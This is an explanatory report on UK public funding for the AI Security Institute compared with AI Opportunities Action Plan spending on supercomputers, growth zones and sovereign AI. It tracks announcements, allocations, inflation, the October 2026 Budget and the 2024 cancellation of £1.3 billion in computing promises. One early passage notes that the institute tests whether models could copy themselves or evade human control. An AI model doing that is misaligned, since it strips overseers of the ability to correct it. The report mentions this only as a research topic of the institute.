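# UK AI Security Institute funding compared with the AI Opportunities Action Plan and public spending on computing

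## What is being compared, and how is the money counted?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The AI Opportunities Action Plan is the government's programme to expand Britain's computing power, data centres, home-grown AI companies and use of AI. Taxpayers fund both, but in very different amounts. Some of the sums ministers announce cover one year and others several, and some pay for salaries and others for machines, so comparing the announced figures directly can give a result that is wrong by a factor of four.

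### The institute and the plan

The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, describes itself as a research organisation inside government. Its staff test leading AI systems before and after companies release them. They examine how much a model could help with a cyber attack, how well its safeguards against misuse work, how reliably it behaves as its makers intended, and whether it could copy itself or evade human control. The institute also researches ways to reduce these risks, offers more than £15 million in grants to outside scientists, and publishes its testing software for anyone to use.

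The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran both programmes, reported on the plan's first year in *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). According to that report, by January 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, some recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had tested 30 frontier models (the most capable systems of their time). In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the institute's tests had found rapid progress in cyber skills. Since late 2024, the tasks that leading models could dependably finish had become twice as long every five months, and the newest models were far above that trend. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes a letter in which the institute briefed the Prime Minister on growing risks, and gives the institute the job of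 publishing proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

The Action Plan dates from January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it for DSIT and made 50 recommendations. The minister Feryal Clark (2025) confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that the government had accepted all of them.

One part of the AI Opportunities Action Plan is public computing. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a set of AI supercomputers that UK researchers and firms may use free of charge, and the government has promised to expand it twentyfold by 2030. Isambard-AI, at Bristol University, started running in July 2025, and in January 2026 ministers confirmed a purchase to increase supercomputing capacity at Cambridge sixfold. The plan also created AI Growth Zones, where data centres get help with planning permission and electricity. DSIT had designated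 five by January 2026, with energy discounts for those in Scotland and North East England. The Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million, invests in British AI firms and gives researchers and start-ups time on public machines. An early grant of £8 million went to OpenBind, a consortium building a dataset for drug discovery.

Much of the plan has nothing to do with building capacity. It includes training courses for workers, a National Data Library, AI tutoring in schools and software that helps NHS staff read chest X-rays. It also includes the institute, whose funding DSIT lists among the plan's achievements under a heading about safe and trusted AI. The two programmes therefore overlap on paper, and any count has to account for the overlap.

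### From an announcement to a payment

A commitment is a minister's announcement of a sum and its purpose. The sum is often an upper limit, such as the "up to £250 million" that DSIT earmarked for extra cloud capacity in the AIRR. The money may not yet be in anyone's budget, and a later minister can reduce or drop the commitment. An allocation is money in a department's budget for a particular financial year, which in Britain runs from April to March. Outturn is what the department actually spent that year. The three figures can differ widely for one project. If a supercomputer arrives a year late, the commitment still stands, but the department underspends its allocation and the spending appears in a later year's outturn.

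In a Spending Review, the Treasury turns many commitments into allocations at once by setting a ceiling on each department's spending for each of several years. The June 2025 review covers research budgets to 2029/30. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Burnham's First Cabinet* cites a research funding allocation that rises from £13.9 billion in 2025/26 to £15.2 billion by 2029/30. Ministers then divide their department's ceiling among its programmes, and Parliament still votes on the money every year, through documents called Estimates.

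Spending Review figures can change before the period ends, because a Budget can add to them or a new government can reopen the whole settlement. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reported that the Treasury had announced a further £120 million for the institute ahead of the October 2026 Budget. The Entrepreneurs Network relayed reports that the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was considering a new spending review that autumn.

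Treasury rules split each department's budget into two pots. Resource spending covers day-to-day costs such as salaries, rent and electricity. Capital spending covers things that last, such as buildings and supercomputers, and a department cannot freely turn capital into pay. DSIT's last budget shows how the pots can grow at different speeds. Horton (2026), in *DSIT spending plans put digital government and AI at heart of reform*, reported that the department's resource budget for 2026/27 would rise by £242.3 million and its capital budget by £722.9 million, measured against the revised plans for the year before. About three quarters of the increase was capital. (Those totals cover everything DSIT did, including government websites and general science, so nobody can read the AI share off them.)

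The distinction matters because the institute mainly needs staff, while the AIRR mainly needs computers. A team of researchers costs roughly the same each year, whereas a supercomputer costs a lot in the year of purchase and then has smaller bills for power and staff over several years. The gap between the two programmes would therefore look enormous in a year of heavy buying and modest in a year of light buying, even if the government's priorities had not changed. Treasury rules also class much research and development as capital, so capital spending can include scientists' pay and does not necessarily go on hardware.

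The funding figures also cover different lengths of time. DSIT records £240 million for the institute at the 2025 Spending Review but doesn't state the period. Spread over four years, that is £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million per financial year that the AI Security Institute gives as its funding. Comparing the £240 million directly with the £66 million would wrongly suggest that the institute's budget had more than tripled. The same mistake causes a larger error in a comparison with the Action Plan, because dividing the cost of a four-year computing programme by one year of the institute's budget makes the ratio about four times too large.

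Official announcements make it easy to confuse annual amounts with single sums. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), a release about the October 2026 Budget, lists £10 million per year for work on AI and jobs in the same package as a single sum of £165 million for a biosecurity initiative.

### Who holds each budget

Until July 2026, DSIT both contained the institute and led work on the Action Plan, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. Burnham abolished the department when he took office, with effect from 21 July where practicable, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Department DBT Renamed DBIST And Assumes Wider Responsibilities*.

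The official fact sheet followed a day later. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. The business department became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), and its remit runs from basic research to helping young firms grow. According to Verdict, that remit includes research funding. The culture department took on telecoms and the Government Digital Service.

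The AIRR, the Growth Zones and the Sovereign AI Unit do not appear in the fact sheet. In August Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the three secretaries of state involved, complaining that ministers had yet to confirm what the redistribution meant in practice (Civil Service World, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*). The three ministers wrote a joint letter dated 8 September (UK Parliament, *Machinery of government changes*, 2026). According to Koopman's summary in City AM, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026), DBIST gets AI growth, investment and infrastructure, and the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet gets the institute. The institute's allocation agrees with the fact sheet, since the new office houses the core of the Cabinet Office. A "small number of policy areas"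 had yet to be assigned.

DBIST probably holds the Sovereign AI Unit, though the Cabinet Office may have a share in running the fund. The unit invests in companies, which fits the wording about AI growth and investment in the ministers' letter and points to DBIST. The business magazine Raconteur instead described governance of the fund as split between DBIST and the Cabinet Office, possibly because Narayan holds his post in both departments. Both published his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). The letter carries more weight than a magazine article, but Koopman's summary of it does not name the unit.

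The case for DBIST is stronger with the Growth Zones. The ministers' letter gave AI infrastructure to DBIST, which Jonathan Reynolds runs as Business Secretary, and areas set aside for data centres are infrastructure on any ordinary reading. Three weeks before the letter, on 18 August, the Cabinet Office issued the press release *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, which might suggest that it had kept the zones. But Reynolds speaks in the release alongside Narayan and refers to "our AI Growth Zones".

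None of these documents names a new owner for the AIRR. DBIST is probably the new owner, because the AIRR is both AI infrastructure and a research facility. But the AIRR could still be among the areas that ministers had not allocated in September, and only a DBIST budget document that includes it would settle the question.

If that reading is right, the institute is now in the Cabinet Office and the building programme is in DBIST, so the new departmental boundary separates the two sides of the comparison almost exactly. One secretary of state could previously weigh them against each other within a single budget, but moving money between them now means moving it between departments. DBIST's budget, unlike the health budget, is also not ring-fenced, as The Entrepreneurs Network points out, so the computing programme must compete for money with everything else the business department does. The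 2026/27 accounts will be harder to follow than earlier ones because DSIT set out its plans for the year shortly before it ceased to exist.

The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that each new department costs at least £15 million upfront, according to Raconteur. That is nearly a quarter of the AI Security Institute's yearly funding. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the AI Security Institute, warned in the same article that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. Losing staff is probably the larger worry for the institute, because it relies mainly on a hundred or so specialists who have offers from industry.

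### What "the gap" means

From here on, "the gap" means public money for AI capability compared with the institute's money over the same years. Capability covers public AI supercomputers, public spending on the Growth Zones and support for British AI firms. It excludes training, data libraries and AI tools for schools and hospitals, although they are part of the Action Plan. Where the government has published only a combined total, that total needs a label listing what else it includes.

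The gap can be measured as a ratio or as a difference in pounds, and one can change while the other stays the same. Suppose capability funding rises from £100 million to £200 million while the institute's funding rises from £10 million to £20 million. The ratio stays at ten to one, but the difference doubles from £90 million to £180 million. It would then be true both that the institute had kept pace, by the ratio, and that it had fallen further behind, by the difference.

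Commitments should be compared only with commitments, and outturn (the money actually spent) only with outturn. Amounts are the cash figures ministers announced, unless the text gives them in real terms (adjusted for inflation). This report treats a figure such as "up to £500 million" as a maximum, since the government may spend less.

This comparison excludes private money. DSIT credits the five Growth Zones with £28.2 billion of investment, but the department's own targeted funding was £5 million for each zone. Guarantees should be listed separately from purchases such as supercomputers, because the public pays out on a guarantee only if the borrower defaults. For example, the Cabinet Office announced that the state-owned National Wealth Fund had guaranteed £202 million of a private developer's financing in Lanarkshire.

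DSIT counts the institute among the plan's achievements, so a published total for the plan may already include the institute's funding. If so, that funding must be subtracted from the total before calculating a ratio, so that it appears on only one side of the comparison.

The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing in the AIRR and in the government's programme for an exascale machine, one able to perform a billion billion calculations a second. Some of the spending on the capability side therefore also serves safety research. This overlap cannot be corrected for, because the institute's description of its resources includes no figure for how much of that machine time it uses. As a result, the gap in pounds somewhat overstates the difference between the two sides' resources.

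## How much money has the institute been given since 2023?

On 24 April 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced the institute's first funding, £100 million. The institute did not exist yet, and the money was for a body called the Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and use AI at least as much as they wanted it to study the dangers. Including later budgets and announcements, the published funding comes to about £529 million for the years up to March 2030. Only £169 million of that is for financial years that had ended by the Budget of October 2026, and the rest is still planned.

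### What the first £100 million was for

Foundation models are AI systems, like those behind ChatGPT, that companies train on huge amounts of data and people can use for many tasks. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* presented the money as start-up funding to give Britain "sovereign" ability in this technology and to spread safe and reliable models across the economy. The Taskforce was to work like the one that bought Covid vaccines, with people from government and industry reporting directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary.

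Only one sentence of the announcement covers how the Taskforce would spend the money. It lists infrastructure for foundation models and procurement for public services, with the aim of creating opportunities for innovation at home. Ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months, and cited faster diagnosis in hospitals and less paperwork for teachers as examples. They also gave the Taskforce a say in how the government invested a separate sum of around £900 million for computing.

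Donelan also said in the announcement that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of these systems, and that the Taskforce would prioritise it. Her argument was partly commercial, since she expected trust to make businesses and the public more willing to adopt AI.

The first £100 million was partly for industrial purposes, and the government did not publish a split. Counting all of it as safety funding overstates what the institute started with, but leaving it out would omit the money that paid for the institute's first research team. In its announcement, the government called the £100 million "initial" funding and did not say whether the Taskforce should spend it in one year or several.

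### From the Taskforce to the institute

The government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023. In a written statement to Parliament that autumn, a minister still described the £100 million as money to help the country adopt the next generation of safe AI.

The purpose changed on 2 November, when Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute. Only part of the Taskforce's work moved to the institute, although the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the launch as putting the Taskforce on a permanent footing. According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute took over the safety research and model testing, along with the research team and the chair, Ian Hogarth. The department kept the policy work of finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities, as Markson's *Government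 AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023) also reported.

The work that stayed behind was the work the April announcement had put first. DSIT did not say how much of the £100 million stayed with it. Most of the money was probably still unspent at that stage, because the government had been building the Taskforce's team for only four months, and a few dozen salaries do not use up £100 million in that time. (A large purchase of computing time could have, but neither announcement mentions one.)

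DSIT nevertheless cited the full £100 million in the November paper as evidence that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country. In April the same money had been for sovereign capability and public procurement. Some of the apparent early investment in safety was therefore relabelled money, but no published figure shows how much.

### The promise to keep paying until 2030

In the November paper, DSIT also promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024/25 level of funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much public money.

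This commitment is weaker than it first appears. Ministers promised to repeat the budget for a year that was still five months away, and they did not disclose its size. The condition also lets any later government drop the commitment by concluding that the institute can manage with less. The promise was a statement of policy, and the government that made it lost office in July 2024.

The later budgets meet the promise on duration, since DSIT's plans contain money for the institute in every year to March 2030. Whether they meet it on the level of funding depends on the missing 2024/25 figure. DSIT's plan from October 2025 gives the institute £60 million a year from 2026/27, which keeps the promise in cash terms only if the 2024/25 budget was £60 million or less.

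Ministers may have kept or broken their 2023 pledge. If the Taskforce planned to spend its £100 million evenly over 2023/24 and 2024/25, the base was £50 million and the later plan exceeds it. But the team was new and small in 2023, so more of the spending may have fallen in the second year. If the base was £80 million, the later plan would be a quarter below the promised level. Nobody can tell whether the pledge was kept without the 2024/25 budget, so any claim either way should cite that figure.

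### The yearly budgets

The earliest yearly figure for the institute in DSIT's research allocations is £66 million, for 2025/26. DSIT (2025) published it in April 2025 and called it "continued investment". It was slightly under half of one per cent of the department's £13.9 billion research budget.

The Spending Review followed in June. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute would receive £240 million as part of a £2 billion settlement for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. In October, DSIT (2025) published a yearly breakdown, confirming that the £240 million covers four years from April 2026, at £60 million a year.

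The table below combines these allocations with a revised figure for 2025/26 that DSIT sent to Parliament in February 2026. It leaves out the extra £120 million from the October 2026 Budget.

| Financial year | Planned budget | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | No yearly figure (£100 million announced in April 2023, no period stated) | Not stated |
| 2024/25 | No yearly figure | Not stated (DSIT recorded no research spending under the institute's name) |
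| 2025/26 | £66 million, later £69 million | Not stated |
| 2026/27 | £60 million | Year in progress |
| 2027/28 | £60 million | |
| 2028/29 | £60 million | |
| 2029/30 | £60 million | |

The drop from £66 million to £60 million is a 9% cut in cash terms, or 13% from the revised £69 million. The institute describes its funding as £66 million per financial year, which matches the first allocation for 2025/26 but is more than DSIT plans to give it from 2026/27 onwards.

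DSIT said in a footnote to the institute's line that the funding reflects "planned activity to maintain current operations" over the period. It did not explain why this would cost £6 million less than the year before. The 2025/26 budget may have included one-off costs, or DSIT may have expected savings. The footnote does show that in October 2025 the government was not planning for the institute to grow.

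Other bodies in the same table did better. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science, gets 13% more in 2029/30 than in 2025/26, and the Space Agency and the National Academies each get 8% more. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which pays for high-risk research, more than doubles, from £184 million to £400 million, and DSIT said it would look for chances to raise it further. Of the table's nine lines, only the AI Security Institute and Britain's contribution to EU research programmes are lower at the end than at the start, and the EU contribution falls mainly because a temporary guarantee scheme is winding down.

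A general shortage of research money does not explain this. In 2023 DSIT said the institute's funding would come from a government research budget rising to £20 billion, and that budget reached £20.4 billion in 2025/26. DSIT's own research budget was also due to grow faster than inflation until 2029/30. The institute receives 0.4% of DSIT's research budget over the four years. Holding the institute's budget at £66 million a year would have cost the department an extra £24 million over that period, out of £58.5 billion.

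DSIT described the figures as a guide and said it would move money between years and between programmes as projects ran late or did well. The table also leaves out about £3 billion of research funding that the department had not finished allocating, some of which could in principle have gone to the institute.

### What inflation does to a flat budget

A budget fixed at £60 million for four years buys less each year as prices rise. The Treasury normally adjusts departmental budgets using the GDP deflator, a measure of prices across the whole economy, so the exact real-terms cut depends on the forecast for that measure.

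If prices rise by 2% a year, the Bank of England's target for consumer prices, they will be 8.2% higher in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The institute's £60 million in 2029/30 would then be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 money, 16% less than the £66 million it received in 2025/26. With inflation of 3% a year, the cut would be 19%.

If inflation ran at 2%, the institute would need about £71 million in 2029/30 to keep the buying power it had in 2025/26. Over the four years to 2029/30 it would need £277 million, about £37 million more than the £240 million in DSIT's plan. These calculations use general inflation, and the institute's costs may well rise faster because it competes with AI companies for staff.

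### What the institute actually spent

All the figures so far are announcements or plans. Outturn, the money actually spent, is much harder to find.

The closest substitute for a figure on actual spending is in DSIT (2026), a memorandum to Parliament on the department's revised budget for 2025/26. In February 2026 the department expected the institute's research budget for the year to be £69.0 million, £3 million more than originally allocated. It didn't explain the increase because it only gave reasons for changes of more than 10%. The memorandum was published seven weeks before the financial year ended, so the institute probably spent close to £69 million, but the figure doesn't account for any money left unspent at the end of March.

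Planned spending in that memorandum can differ greatly from the original budgets. The Office for Life Sciences' research budget fell from £129 million at the start of 2025/26 to £22 million by February, partly because DSIT had transferred money to other bodies. The institute's budget was steady by comparison.

The memorandum lists no research spending for the institute in 2024/25. The stated reason is that the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26". Taken literally, this conflicts with the Prime Minister's launch of the institute in November 2023, 17 months earlier, and with DSIT's own description of the £66 million as continued investment.

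The zero probably appears because DSIT paid for the institute from a broader line in the research budget until April 2025, then gave it a line of its own. The line for other DSIT programmes had an outturn of about £624 million in 2024/25, easily enough to include the institute. DSIT may also have recorded some of the earlier spending as something other than research. In either case, the zero doesn't show that the institute spent nothing, and using it as a baseline would produce a false increase of £69 million in one year.

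In the overview of its 2025/26 annual report and accounts, published in July 2026, DSIT (2026) credited the institute with reaching access agreements with the major AI developers but did not state the cost of the institute's work.

The way Parliament approves spending adds to the difficulty. MPs vote on large totals for each department, which the Estimates divide under broad headings. The institute has no heading of its own, and one heading combines AI with broadband, the media regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator. DSIT provided the separate figure for the institute only because the Commons science committee had asked for a breakdown of research spending, and it noted that the breakdown was not a firm spending commitment. The institute was also not on the memorandum's list of ring-fenced budgets, whose savings a department may not use to cover pressures elsewhere without the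 Treasury's permission.

The 2025 Spending Review set DSIT's capital budget for 2029/30 but not its day-to-day budget. The institute has a funding figure for that year only because its money counts as research spending, which is classed as capital.

The breakdown for the science committee compares each year's planned spending with the previous year's actual spending, so the next edition should show what the institute spent in 2025/26. Now that the institute has moved, the Cabinet Office would have to decide whether to publish that figure.

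### The £120 million in the October 2026 Budget

On 24 October 2026, a year after the government had planned for no growth, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute to pay for research, tests of new AI systems and the development of technical standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the same sum appeared in the Budget four days later. Both announcements refer to the same money. techUK's *Budget Bytes*, the technology trade body's list of Budget measures, includes £120 million for the institute only once.

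The Treasury did not say in its announcement how many years the institute's money will cover. CNA and techUK also reported the sum without giving a period. The omission is odd because the Treasury specified in the same announcement that £23 million for another new body, the AI Economics Institute, would cover "the next three years".

If the money is meant to fit within the existing plans to March 2030, it could reasonably cover either all four years of the current settlement or only the three years from April 2027. The first of the four years, 2026/27, was already more than half over at the time of the Budget.

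| Financial year | DSIT's plan of October 2025 | With £120 million over four years | With £120 million over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | £60 million | £90 million | £60 million |
| 2027/28 | £60 million | £90 million | £100 million |
| 2028/29 | £60 million | £90 million | £100 million |
| 2029/30 | £60 million | £90 million | £100 million |
| Total | £240 million | £360 million | £360 million |

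The three-year reading looks more likely. The institute would struggle to spend an extra £30 million on staff and contracts in the five months left of 2026/27, and three years is the period the Treasury gave for the AI Economics Institute. But the evidence is thin. Three years could also mean 2026/27 to 2028/29, when DSIT's day-to-day budgets run out, and the institute's funding would then fall back to £60 million in the final year. The word "investment" could also cover one large purchase early on.

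If all the money arrives by March 2030, the institute will have £360 million over the four years instead of £240 million, an increase of half. That total is safe to use for comparisons over the whole period, but a claim about any single year would need the missing yearly breakdown.

At 2% inflation, about £37 million of the £120 million increase would only restore the buying power of the institute's original 2025/26 budget, which the earlier plan would have reduced. The other £83 million or so would be real growth. On the three-year reading, the institute would have £100 million in the last year. That is worth about £92 million in 2025/26 prices, 40% more than it had in 2025/26. On the four-year reading, the real rise would be 26%.

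The Budget money also changes whether the government appears to meet its 2023 promise. The institute now gets an average of £90 million a year over the four years, which meets the promised level in cash terms unless the 2024/25 budget was higher. The 2024/25 budget could only have been that high if the original £100 million was used very unevenly. On the three-year reading, however, the institute still gets £60 million in 2026/27, which could fall short of the promise.

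The £120 million appears to be new money. The Treasury called it additional. Before the Budget, techUK had asked for more funding for the institute, and it later described the AI security package as new but said the government had repackaged existing funds for quantum technology. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) also states that the government has fully funded all the Budget's measures over the forecast period, which runs to 2031/32.

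Even so, the later years are not settled. The Budget document refers to a coming 10 Year Plan and to the next spending review, which could reset the institute's allocation for any year that has not begun. Three of the four years in the table had not begun when the Chancellor delivered the Budget.

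## What computing did the government promise before the 2024 election, and what was cancelled after it?

Between March and November 2023, Conservative ministers promised about £1.6 billion for public supercomputers. Labour won the July 2024 election, and by early August its ministers had cancelled £1.3 billion of that, saying their predecessors had never put the money in a budget. The Treasury's tables mostly support this claim. The remaining £300 million was for two machines, at Bristol and Cambridge. None of the cancelled money belonged to the institute.

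### The £900 million of March 2023

Jeremy Hunt, then Chancellor, made the first promise in his Budget of 15 March 2023. A week earlier an independent study, the Future of Compute Review, had found that Britain's most powerful computer ranked only 28th in the world, and that its AI researchers already needed much larger machines. The review called for an exascale computer, built in stages and reaching full power by 2026, according to EPCC's *UK Exascale comes a big step closer*. (EPCC is the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre.)

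Hunt told MPs "I today commit around £900 million of funding", as quoted in Computing's *UK pledges £900 million towards exascale supercomputer*. The UK government was more cautious in the Budget document, where it promised to invest "in the region of" that sum in an exascale computer and the AIRR, with the first spending that year, subject to the usual business case, which is a department's argument that a project is worth its cost. Large projects need an approved business case before the main spending starts.

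The Budget document didn't divide the £900 million between the two projects. The supercomputing researcher Peter Coveney and a colleague wrote in *The UK’s lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute* that it was unclear whether ministers wanted a separate AI machine or only meant that an exascale computer built from graphics chips would also suit AI.

On Budget day an MP asked which department's budget the money would come from. A week later, in *ICT*, the science minister George Freeman (2023) named no department and said the timetable would follow once the business case was finished. The later argument was over the question the MP had asked.

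Ministers chose the sites while the approvals were still going on. In September they announced a machine for Bristol, called Isambard-AI, and the UK government's *Bristol set to host UK’s most powerful supercomputer to turbocharge AI innovation* gave the £900 million as its backing. In October they named Edinburgh as the preferred home for the first phase of the exascale service. UKRI's *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced* traced the funding to the same £900 million. (UKRI is UK Research and Innovation.)

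### Isambard-AI, Dawn and another £500 million

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, raised the AIRR's funding from £100 million to £300 million. Of this, £225 million was for Isambard-AI, according to both the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* and the University of Bristol's *Unprecedented £225m investment to create UK's most powerful supercomputer in Bristol* (2023). Hewlett Packard Enterprise was to build the machine with 5,000 Nvidia chips.

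The rest was for Dawn, a smaller Cambridge machine with just over 1,000 Intel chips. Dell and the British firm StackHPC supplied the machine. The government's release gave no price for Dawn, but ITPro's *UK supercomputer boom as HPE and Dell receive funding* put Dell's award at £75 million, exactly the remaining amount.

Isambard-AI was not a substitute for the exascale machine. Its planned speed was just over 200 petaflops, or 200 million billion calculations a second, about a fifth of exascale. ITPro also reported a speed of 21 exaflops, but that figure is for AI work, which can use less precise numbers. Simulations of the climate or new materials usually need more precise numbers, and scientists in those fields were among the intended users of Edinburgh's machine.

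Hunt made the last of the promises three weeks later, in the UK government's *Autumn Statement 2023* (2023). He added £500 million for AI computing over the two financial years from April 2024 to March 2026, to help researchers and smaller firms develop foundation models. This brought "total planned investment" in computing to more than £1.5 billion, according to the statement.

The government did not publish how it calculated that total, but the calculation can be reconstructed from later figures. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* attributed £100 million of the March money to the AIRR. That leaves £800 million for the exascale computer, the amount Labour later cancelled. With the extra £200 million for the AIRR and the £500 million from the Autumn Statement, the promises come to about £1.6 billion. If ministers had taken the extra £200 million out of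 the original £900 million, the total would have been £1.4 billion, less than the government's figure.

| Promise | Date | Amount | After August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exascale computer, later assigned to Edinburgh | March 2023 | About £800 million | Cancelled |
| AIRR, first sum | March 2023 | £100 million | Kept |
| AIRR, increase | 1 November 2023 | £200 million | Kept |
| Further AI computing | 22 November 2023 | £500 million | Cancelled |
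| Total | | About £1.6 billion | £300 million kept |

### The cancellation

The new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the affected organisations of his decision in the summer of 2024. BBC News made it public in *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. DSIT said the previous government had promised the £800 million and the £500 million but never allocated them in the department's budget. It presented the decision as one of many that ministers had to make across Whitehall because of "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments".

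Rachel Reeves, the new Chancellor, claimed that same week that the Conservatives had left a £22 billion hole in the public finances. Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’* (2024) placed the decision in that context. The exascale money dated from March 2023, although much of the coverage described the cancelled funding as less than a year old. The £500 million and the choice of Edinburgh were that recent.

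DSIT said it had already distributed the AIRR's existing £300 million and that the work would continue as planned, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. Ministers therefore cancelled about four fifths of the computing programme by value.

### What "unfunded" meant

According to DSIT, the £1.3 billion was committed but never allocated. The Treasury's tables are consistent with this. A table in the March 2023 Budget lists, year by year, every decision that directly changed government borrowing. It includes an AI research prize of £5 million a year for two years, but not the £900 million. The UK government also stated in the Budget that it would fund new capital commitments on top of its existing spending plans, so any new money for the supercomputers should have appeared in the table.

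The Autumn Statement has a similar table, which also has no separate line for the £500 million. One line combines "other previously announced increases to departmental spending" for the whole of government and totals £320 million over two years. Even if all of that had been for computing, which is very unlikely, it would have covered only about a quarter of the £1.3 billion.

Timing made the problem worse, because departments had firm budgets only until the Spending Review period ended in March 2025. The second year of the £500 million fell after that date, and much of the cost of the Edinburgh machine probably did too. The Treasury could still have recorded this later spending, because the table includes specific commitments beyond March 2025. For example, it lists £10 million in 2025/26 and £30 million in each of the following three years for a scheme to help small manufacturers use digital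 technology.

The Conservatives may still have had a way to pay. The tables show only changes to total spending and borrowing, so they would not include a project that DSIT intended to fund from its existing research budget. The UK government (2023) called the £500 million a "new" investment in its November release, but a new investment can still be funded from an existing budget. Paying that way, however, would have meant taking £1.3 billion from other research or relying on a future Spending Review to provide it. Nobody in the old government has pointed to a budget line that held the money.

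### The argument between the parties

In response to DSIT, Andrew Griffith, the Conservative shadow secretary, told BBC News that when the election was called, officials had advised ministers that the department would probably underspend its 2024/25 budget. He argued that the department therefore could not be as short of money as Labour claimed.

An underspend might have paid for the first few months of work, but it was a saving in a single year, and the supercomputers needed money over several years. Griffith gave no figure for it and did not say that DSIT had allocated the £1.3 billion. His reply therefore makes the department's finances look healthier than Labour suggested, but does not rebut the claim that the money had not been allocated.

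In November, Kyle went further than his department had, telling a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place" because the Conservatives had not funded it. According to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024), he was annoyed at being criticised in August and at having to apologise for pausing an unfunded project.

That is an overstatement. The project had a preferred site and a place in the approvals process, and the university had put up a building for it, but there was no budget for the machine. Most large public projects go through a stage when ministers have announced them but the Treasury has not yet allocated the full cost. The lack of an allocation made the Edinburgh computer easy to drop, but Labour could have funded it instead, and the government later revived the project.

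The Conservatives also deserve some of the blame. They announced the money as a firm commitment in March 2023 but had still not budgeted for most of it by the election 16 months later. Universities and companies had to plan around a promise that any new Chancellor could withdraw without cutting a department's budget.

### Edinburgh and the researchers

The University of Edinburgh had said the exascale machine would be 50 times faster than any computer in Britain, and had already spent £31 million on a building to house it. BBC News reported that the university's principal, Peter Mathieson, was urgently seeking a meeting with Kyle. The university said publicly that it was ready to work with the government on the next phase of the technology.

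The £31 million, about 4% of the £800 million, is the only known spending on the cancelled projects, and it went on the building rather than computers. The money was not necessarily wasted, because the building could still be used if a later government bought a machine for it.

Chris van der Kuyl, a technology businessman, called the cancellation "idiotic", and the start-up founder Barney Hussey-Yeo thought it would push more entrepreneurs to America. Sue Daley of techUK told BBC News that Britain had clearly signalled that it wanted to host the new computers, and that ministers needed to make new proposals quickly. A Times Higher Education headline compared the cancellation to HS2, the high-speed railway that ministers had cut short after years of work.

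The researchers complained mainly about unpredictability. Coveney and Highfield (2024) argued in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* that Britain needed a long-term plan that would not change with each government. Coveney had argued this for years, and in his article on the 2023 Budget he recalled that the research council responsible for supercomputers had announced in 2010 that Britain would have no national machine after 2012.

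This criticism holds whichever party is right about the budget. Specialists have to design a building, a power supply and software around a particular type of computer, and they need to know years ahead that it will arrive. A promise without allocated funding gives them little to plan on. But the criticism doesn't settle whether the Edinburgh machine was the best use of £800 million in 2024, a question ministers facing a deficit would have had to ask about any project.

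### Did the institute lose money as well?

The Edinburgh computer and the extra AIRR funding account for the whole £1.3 billion that was cancelled, so the cancellation did not include the institute's budget. DSIT's public explanation was also about computing.

A smaller, unannounced cut is possible in principle, because the 2024/25 budget is missing. There is no evidence of one, and DSIT described the following year's money as "continued investment", which would be an odd phrase to use soon after a large cut.

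The institute probably lost future computing time. In November 2023 ministers had given the Frontier AI Taskforce priority access to the AIRR, and said the resource would support the institute's research too. A larger AIRR would have given the safety researchers more machines to use. It is impossible to say how many more, because the government hadn't published plans for what the £500 million would buy.

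The cancellation also casts doubt on the institute's claim to have priority access to £1.5 billion of computing. The Autumn Statement of 2023 gave the same figure for total planned investment in computing. If the institute took its figure from there, it includes the £1.3 billion that Labour cancelled in the summer of 2024. The claim would then have been inaccurate in late 2024, though it may be accurate again because ministers have since promised other machines.

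### What was left in late 2024

By the end of 2024, the remaining programme consisted of two supercomputers, with £300 million in funding. The main construction project was Isambard-AI in Bristol, which had £225 million. The government had said the AIRR's machines would be running from summer 2024, but the complete Isambard-AI did not start until July 2025.

Dawn, which had about £75 million in funding, was almost certainly in use by then. ITPro reported in November 2023 that Dell and its partners had installed it and expected it to be fully running within two months. Cambridge Open Zettascale Lab's *AI for Research*, an undated page from the team that built Dawn, describes it as operational.

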